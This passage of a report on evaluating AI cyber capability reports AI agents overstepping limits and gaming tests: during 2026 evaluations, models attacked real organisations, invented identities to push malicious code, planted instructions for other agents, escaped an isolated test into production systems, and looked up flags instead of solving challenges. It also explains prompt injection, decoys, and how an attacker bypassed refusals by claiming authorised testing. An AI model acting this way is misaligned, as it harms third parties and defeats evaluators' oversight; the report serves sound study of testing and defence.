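Exposed flags were therefore about nine times as common as recalled or looked-up ones. This contrasts with the CTFusion logs, probably in part because Milner and colleagues ran D-CIPHER in its default form, without the added search tool. Blocking internet access would have removed only a few of the unsupported flags. Preventing the rest would require challenges that don't expose the flag.

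The few cases in which agents looked up or recalled the answer show how a broken test encourages this. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target because the network failed to resolve its address, so it went to the contest organisers' public repository and found the flag in the write-up. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the right flag. Ordinary scoring counts both runs as successes.

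Observed attacks backed 62–87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The share was lowest on Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges on which agents also recovered the fewest flags. A hard benchmark therefore does not necessarily force an agent to do the intended work.

Milner and colleagues then rescored every model, counting only flags that followed an observed attack. They report that scores fell by 17.4–22.6%. These must be percentage points, because the success rate over all 1,388 usable runs falls from 76.1% to 55.5%, a drop of 20.6 points, or 27% in relative terms. The new rule is stricter than it needs to be, because it rejects the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning, and a person who decodes a message on paper has solved that challenge. Accepting those flags would reduce the overall drop to 12.3 points.

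Stricter scoring also changed the ranking of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. On the Hack The Box challenges it was −0.06, so the old ranking there gave no indication of the new one. But the size of the correction varied by at most 5.2 points between models, so any two models that swapped places overall were at most that far apart under the old scoring. This matters to a buyer choosing between close competitors, but it doesn't mean that a weak model had been mistaken for a strong one. The choice of benchmark explained much more of the difference between runs than the choice of model did.

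These figures depend on the judges being right. Security researchers rejudged 92 runs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a demonstrated solution and 86.7% of the verdicts of an exposed flag. If those rates hold for all the runs, the judges were wrong about roughly 50 of the 770 demonstrated solutions and 20 of the 151 exposed flags, and the share backed by an attack would be about 70% instead of 72.9%. Milner and colleagues add that on very easy challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell an attack from a shortcut, because the challenge may require only reading a file.

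### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, log extracts and web pages as one sequence of tokens, and it has been trained to follow instructions in that sequence. Scaffolding can mark which part is data, and developers can train the model to give less weight to requests inside that part. These measures make the model less likely to follow such requests, but they don't rule it out. An ordinary database can avoid this problem by receiving a command and its data through separate channels, so that it doesn't run the data as a command.

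Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a model will read as data. Anyone who can write to a source that the agent reads can attempt it. For a triage agent, that includes people who email the company or whose activity appears in its logs, so the text the agent most needs to examine is often text that an attacker has influenced. A shared knowledge base adds to the risk because a single altered document can reach every agent that searches it.

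Detection helps, but planted text can still get through. If a filter misses 2% of planted passages and an attacker places 30 different ones, each with the same independent chance of getting through, at least one does about 45% of the time. Defenders therefore also try to limit what a deceived agent can do. If an agent that reads incoming mail can label messages but can't send any or change an account, planted text can at worst produce a wrong label. Consequential actions can go through a person or a fixed rule that does not read the mail.

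In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), the practices include giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list and sending permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. These measures work whether a planted instruction or the agent's own plan causes the unwanted action.

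### Decoys

A defender can also plant false information. A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that looks useful but has no real function, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. A canary is a smaller decoy, such as a password or file that no one has reason to touch, and its owner gets an alarm when someone does. The October practices suggest placing canaries in test environments to detect agents that have gone beyond their intended limits.

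Decoys work because an intruder lacks information about the target. Suppose the company with 200 internal services from the section on target information adds ten decoys. An intruder's agent that checks 20 of the 210 services at random has about a 64% chance of touching at least one decoy. With an accurate inventory of the real services, it can avoid them all. A map alone may not be enough, since it gave several agents little help in Liu and colleagues' decoy-filled networks. A defender's own agent can also waste rounds on decoys or report them as faulty servers unless it has a list of them. That list needs as much protection as a password.

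To detect copying in a test, an evaluator can also plant a fake write-up among the documents an agent can search, with a distinctive wrong flag at the end. If the agent submits that flag, it copied the answer without checking it. This method catches only careless copying, because an agent that tries the flag, sees it fail and goes on to solve the challenge leaves a record much like an honest one.

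### The internet-access incidents of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what attackers could do with advanced models. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It switched off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

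Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

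Leaked, false and planted information all played some part. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. This false information came from the evaluators, but it explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. One agent tried to plant instructions where it thought other automated systems might pick them up. Another left public messages and accounts for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Those later runs were not independent of the earlier one, so a pass@k figure calculated from them could be too high.

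AISI could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The team recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

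Other cases began with a mistake about the test environment. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a Claude model reached real organisations from an environment that should have been sealed. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a faulty configuration gave it access. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the live internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated and did not reconsider. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

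OpenAI had a similar case with the same test supplier, the security company Irregular. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. The commentary rightly separates these errors from another OpenAI incident, in which models escaped an isolated test by exploiting an unknown vulnerability and entered production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A correct prompt might have prevented the Irregular cases, but the escape called for stronger isolation.

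### What a test without the internet leaves out

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and revised how it designs tests and their environments, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Its evaluators must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

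Companies have taken similar steps. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal tests, dropped some public benchmarks or moved them offline, and added detection to its web tools. The new detection blocked every case Anthropic had already found, but that is weak evidence that it would block new kinds of cases. OpenAI now gives its most advanced models a stored copy of the web during training, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, though some of its testing still needs outside connections.

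AISI's original reason for opening the internet shows what evaluators lose by closing it. A closed test can't measure whether an agent recognises that it lacks a tool, finds a suitable one and gets it working. It also can't measure how well an agent uses information newer than its stored documents, or how it chooses between good and bad sources on the open web. Evaluators can install the tools beforehand, but then they have chosen the tools for the agent, just as they choose its information when they give it the one relevant CVE record.

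The loss may be smaller for the strongest models. In December 2026 AISI published results from its most heavily defended range, a simulated research company with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models built or repaired their own tools, so a missing download would have held them back less than it would a weaker model. However, a misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected systems without first taking over the outer machines.

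A stored copy of the web lets an agent search for information during a test that is closed to the internet. In a test of patch management, an evaluator could put yesterday's advisory for the company's mail server among several hundred others and remove any page that gives the answer to the test. Every model would have the same pages to search, and no request would reach a real site. The test would still leave out some of the job, such as noticing that the supplier has corrected its advisory while the agent is working.

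## What augmentation implies for judging capability

A test score measures a model together with its tools, instructions and the rest of its set-up, but people often read it as a fact about the model alone. A common argument in AI safety is that this can mislead, because changing the set-up can raise the score with little effort. The people who later use the model, including attackers, may have tools, data or facts that the tester did not supply. A test with little augmentation therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the model can perhaps do a good deal more.

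If the argument is right, a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe to release, or that it would be useless to a security team looking for faults in its own network.

### When a score is a lower bound

Let $s(m,a,e)$ be the success rate of model $m$ with augmentation $a$ in environment $e$, which includes the target system and anyone defending it. For a person with budget $b$, let $A(b)$ be the set of augmentations that this person could build and run. The best result open to that person is

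$$C(m,e,b)=\max_{a\in A(b)} s(m,a,e)$$

Suppose a tester tries one augmentation, $a_0$. If $a_0$ belongs to $A(b)$, then $s(m,a_0,e)$ is at most $C$, because $C$ is the maximum over a set that includes $a_0$.

Suppose a software company wants to know how many of 100 known flaws a model can patch. The model patches 60 with only a terminal, 50 with a store of outdated advisories, and 75 with lessons from earlier repairs. A tester who tried only the outdated advisories would report 50. That is a correct lower bound, since the company could reach 75, but it is lower than the 60 the tester would have found with the terminal alone. Adding tools or documents to a test can therefore make the bound worse. Augmentation that lowers the score doesn't refute the lower-bound argument, because a user can leave it out.

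The inequality fails if the tester gives the agent something users will lack, such as a correct hint about the flaw's location or an undefended target. It also fails if the score counts false successes, such as answers the agent looked up. The inequality applies to the true success rate, so a lucky score from a few runs can exceed $C$.

Capability is only one part of risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment must also consider whether attackers adopt a model and how much harm they could do with it.

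### The same models in two systems

Peng and colleagues' April 2026 comparison gives the clearest evidence that a score reflects the whole system, not just the model. They ran two of their 13 penetration-testing systems on five models each. One system uses a single agent built on a commercial coding program. The other, the best of the 13, starts several agents at once and gives each a different lead. The scores below are again out of 130.

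| Model | Single-agent system | Parallel system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 77 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 68 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 |

Opus 4.6 ranked first and GPT-5.2 last in both systems, but the order in between depended on the scaffolding. Gemini ranked second in the single-agent system and fourth in the parallel one, where it solved no hard challenges. Peng and colleagues attribute much of this to the round limit. On one challenge, Gemini had found the flaw and where to exploit it within 30 rounds, but then the scaffolding stopped it.

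GPT-5.2 did badly partly because the single-agent system ends the task at the first round without a tool call. GPT-5.2 sometimes paused to summarise after about 20 of its 100 rounds, which ended the run. A different stopping rule might have given it a much better score, but Peng and colleagues did not try one. GPT-5.2 also invented flags in both systems, which a new stopping rule would not have fixed.

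The same study also shows the limits of augmentation. On DeepSeek-Chat, the two plain coding agents scored 72 and 69, beating nine of the 13 specialised systems. The best specialised system beat the better plain agent by 16 points. Replacing DeepSeek-Chat with Opus 4.6 added 22 points to the single-agent system and 18 to the parallel one, so the best specialised scaffolding added about as much as one change of model. A tester who uses a good general coding agent is therefore unlikely to do much worse than most available systems could, at least on web challenges like these.

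### A gain of 40% for $36

The usual evidence for the claim that improvement is cheap is the Princeton-led experiment described in the sections on prompts and retraining. Wei and colleagues started with an agent that solved 58% of its 36 test challenges in a single try. Within the eight-hour computing budget, which they estimate at less than $36, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or roughly eight more challenges.

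The result comes from a weak model on easy challenges. It also compares one unaided try with many tries using rewritten instructions, so repetition accounts for part of the gain. Most of the gain would disappear against a system that allows only one try. The $36 cost covers the computing but not the work of designing the method.

However, real attackers could use outside help that the experiment ruled out. Wei and colleagues mention web browsing and people who study the failures and edit the instructions themselves.

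The 40% figure should not be applied to other models, because relative gain depends on the starting score. An agent that starts at 58% can gain at most 72%, and one that already solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most about 5%. An agent that solves two hard tasks out of 100 gains 50% by solving a third.

Wei and colleagues' practical recommendation still applies. They want evaluators to keep raising the number of tries and rounds until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped. They list seven earlier evaluations from 2023 to 2025, including tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Five allowed repeated tries and two varied the number of rounds. None let the agent rewrite its instructions after a failure, retrain its model or redesign its workflow.

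### What real users add

The third premise is that users may have augmentation that the tester lacked. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built a framework around Claude Code and aimed it at about 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group relied overwhelmingly on public security tools, and its own code mostly connected them to the model. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed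 the claim that the attack was unprecedented. Anthropic could see only the activity on its own service, so outsiders have little evidence to check the percentages against.

Some attackers need no special framework. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers recovered from a server the attacker had broken into. The attacker gave short, vague requests, and the agents did the research and wrote the code. Claude flagged only nine policy violations in those sessions and Codex one, and the attacker got around most of them by presenting the work as authorised testing. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

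Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse. It concluded that orchestration, the ability to coordinate tools and agents, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught.

These cases support the premise, because attackers do connect models to tools and targets they choose. But testers often switch off the model's misuse safeguards and rarely put defenders in the simulated network, which gives them advantages that attackers lack.

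### Whether better models need less help

In 2025, special scaffolding seemed essential for attacks that cross several machines. Carnegie Mellon researchers attributed much of their agents' success to a layer that handled planning and delegated the detailed work, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025). *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) states that leading models increasingly manage such attacks without extra infrastructure. Deng and colleagues similarly observe that newer models need less instruction in common security programs. In Peng and colleagues' table, the gap between the two systems also narrowed from 11 points with DeepSeek-Chat to 7 with Opus 4.6, but a single success on a hard challenge is worth 5 points, so the change may be due to chance.

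Security companies tend to take the other side. CyberScoop's *Forget the model* describes a test in which the security company Cato Networks connected GPT-5.5 and a specialised version of that model to its own scaffolding. The agent completed full attack chains across six simulated scenarios, in as little as 40 minutes, and did best when the scaffolding supplied context about the operation. The article gives no results for the same models without the scaffolding, and most of the people it quotes work for companies that build such scaffolding.

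Peng and colleagues' logs contain a better result for the scaffolding side. In their single-agent system, the main agent can hand a subtask to a helper. DeepSeek-Chat never used the helper. Opus 4.6, the stronger model, used it on a few hard challenges, and on one of them the helper succeeded because it started with a clean context window.

How long an augmentation stays useful probably depends on what it supplies. A wrapper that makes up for a model's poor command syntax loses its value once the model knows the syntax. An inventory of a company's servers stays useful because training can't teach a model what the company installed last month. Permission to read the company's logs and a safe copy of its mail server for testing patches also stay useful. Testers should therefore expect purpose-built tools and long instructions to matter less over time, and target information and access to keep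 mattering.

Test scores can also understate the effect of augmentation. If a model already solves 98 of 100 tasks, scaffolding can help it solve at most two more. The scaffolding may still matter on harder tasks that the test doesn't include.

### RAND's chatbots and agents

Two studies from RAND, a US research institute, seem to show how quickly the danger has grown. AISI commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 157 people run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. The trial measured uplift, or how much AI help improved people's results, on three complete attack exercises.

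The uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest exercise, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technically skilled participants. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

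In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retried the same challenges using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The full set of challenges cost less than $20 to solve.

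Between the two studies, both the model and the tool changed. The 2025 participants had chatbots, which give advice that a person has to carry out, while Claude Code runs the commands itself. RAND's results therefore fill two cells of a table with four:

| | Chatbot that advises a person | Agent that runs commands |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Harder challenges almost never solved | Not tested |
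| April 2026 models | Not tested | Every challenge solved in under an hour |

An invented defensive example shows why the empty cells matter. Suppose volunteers without technical training try to restore failed servers, with these success rates:

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 30% |
| Newer model | 20% | 90% |

The total improvement, from 10% to 90%, is 80 points. A better model alone adds 10 points and an agent alone adds 20. The other 50 appear only when the volunteers have both. Someone who saw only the 10% and 90% results could wrongly credit all 80 points to the model or all of them to the agent.

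To fill RAND's table, researchers would randomly assign similar people to the four combinations, with the same time limit and safeguards. They would also have to reset the target after every run. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model take advantage of progress another model had made on the same target, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low.

Other evidence suggests that the missing top-right cell would not be near zero. The 2025 espionage group used an agent running a 2025 model for most of its tactical work, and agents in that year's BountyBench tests exploited up to two thirds of the flaws they were pointed to. But the espionage group had skilled operators and the BountyBench agents were given specific flaws, so neither case shows what a novice could have done.

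The practical conclusion of the RAND work doesn't depend on separating the two causes, because anyone who can install a coding agent now gets both changes at once. But a regulator deciding whether to worry about models or about the software around them needs results for the combinations of model and software that are missing.

### Zero Energy

AISI's December 2026 test on Zero Energy, a range that simulates a research company, comes closest to showing what a current model can do with almost no help. AISI built the range over five months with the security company SpecterOps and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research. AISI gave the agents a network connection but no login details, and told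 them only that they had to gain administrative control of the research network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

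Help Net Security reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents had no internet access and made their own tools. They also formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, which AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. The toolmaking suggests that testers may not need to supply specialised tools to learn what a strong model can do.

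AISI describes the result as a minimum, and says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve it. But several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be:

| Condition in the test | Effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against misuse switched off | Easier |
| Automatic protection on the machines, but nobody watching or responding | Easier |
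| A faulty router let the agents reach internal services directly | Easier |
| One Windows security feature off, and patches only from before September 2026 | Easier than against a fully patched network |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human guidance | Harder |
| Small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |

AISI's claim therefore holds for the simulated network, where anyone could add better scaffolding and do at least as well. It doesn't give a minimum success rate against a company with a security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or escape a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely,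 that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

Other tests agree that the change of model mattered most. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same two test suites gave these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
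| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard FrontierCyber challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best. The zero at the elite level is only a lower bound on capability, since more time or better tools might have produced a success, but it is still evidence that the newest models don't defeat every target.

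### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can often use the same augmentation more easily than defenders. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army Cyber Institute, note that one person can deploy offensive automation with little infrastructure, while defensive automation requires integration, validation and agreement across an organisation. Defenders also have more to lose from an agent's mistakes, because crashing the company's own server causes the kind of outage the agent was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker loses little by crashing a stranger's server.

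In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that the main obstacles for defenders are organisational rather than technical, which he calls an inconvenient truth. The NCSC advises organisations to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the safest ones first. These are often tasks in which the agent advises a person and changes nothing itself.

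A timeline with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose a supplier publishes a patch for the mail server, and attackers start studying the patch to learn what it fixes.

| Defender's step | No AI | With AI | With AI and an emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the affected servers | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Test the patch on a copy | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Wait for approval and a maintenance slot | 72 hours | 72 hours | 6 hours |
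| Total | 96 hours | 77 hours | 11 hours |

If attackers without AI need 120 hours to produce a working attack, the company finishes 24 hours ahead of them. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 15 hours, the company is exposed for 62 hours, even though its technical work is almost five times as fast. If a rule allows urgent patches to go in after six hours, the company finishes four hours ahead. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy, to patch within hours instead of days, is about shortening this wait.

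Defenders also have advantages, such as inside information and the chance to practise on copies of their systems. UK government pilots have used advanced models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Much of the gain available to defenders is in ordinary maintenance. According to the summary of the NCSC's annual report in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and flaws in remote services.

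On this evidence, attackers probably gain more in the short run, because they can use a new model on the day it comes out. Their advantage should be smallest against software makers that can test and ship fixes quickly, and largest against organisations with old systems and few staff. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* predicts that hospitals and schools will struggle for this reason. They have little time to prepare, since models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, according to AISI's estimate. Withdrawing a model or banning accounts does not stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

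Most evaluations can't settle the question, because they measure only the attacking side. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which active defenders can detect and counter the agent. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A useful design would run the same attacking agent against two defending teams, one with AI help and one without.

### What an evaluation should disclose

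A reader can judge how loose a lower bound is only by knowing what the agent had. This is what a useful disclosure might contain for a test of an agent that patches a company's servers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and scaffolding | Exact versions, and the rule that ends a run |
| Tools | Terminal and test programs, but no vulnerability scanner |
| Data | Suppliers' advisories up to 1 November, with the test's answers removed |
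| Target information | An inventory of 200 services, with no hint about which ones have flaws |
| Budget | Five runs per task, each with up to 10 million tokens and four hours |
| Internet access | None; a stored copy of the web instead |
| Human help | Restarting hung programs only |
| Check for success | Tests that the agent could not see, run on a fresh copy |

Reports on tests of offensive agents should also state whether the model's safeguards were on, where in the network the agent started, and whether anyone was defending the network. Testers can publish each tool's type and its effect on the score without publishing the tool itself, and give the details to a trusted reviewer.

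The token budget is easy to leave out when reporting a result, and it can determine that result. AISI estimates a cyber time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two newer models then came close to 100% success on the longest tasks despite the limit. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high to calculate a horizon.

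The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range used about 29 times the 2.5 million token limit. A tester who applied that limit would have stopped the run after 3% of its tokens and recorded a failure. AISI states its token limits in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For its harder capture-the-flag tasks, it averages five runs of up to 50 million tokens each, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks.

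A curve of success against cost tells readers much more about what a user with more money could do than a score at a single budget, because it shows whether the score was still rising when the money ran out. Testers should also run at least two kinds of scaffolding, a plain coding agent and the best specialised system they can find. Peng and colleagues found that either one can score higher, and that the choice can change which model looks better.

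### What frameworks and rules ask for

AI developers use their own frameworks to decide when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two alternative conditions for its "Critical" level of cyber capability. One is that a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real systems without human help. This condition counts augmentation as part of the model's capability, although a company still has to choose which tools to test.

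Safeguard results need the same disclosure as capability results, because a refusal rate for a single request is of little use without the number of attempts an attacker can make. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and tightens the limits on those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder than this calculation assumes.

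The European Union comes closest to writing the lower-bound argument into official guidance. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The accompanying voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for testers to match the tools, scaffolding and effort that realistic misusers could bring. This is stricter than testing the model alone, but the developer still judges what a realistic misuser has.

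Britain has no comparable duty. Its government has promised to consider stronger protections and to look at how organisations report serious AI incidents. ITPro reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the plans for having "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". AISI tests major US models before release, but only with the companies' cooperation.

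Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. Such a rule would have to specify the augmentation to use in testing, or a company could comply by testing a model as a chatbot while its customers use it as an agent.
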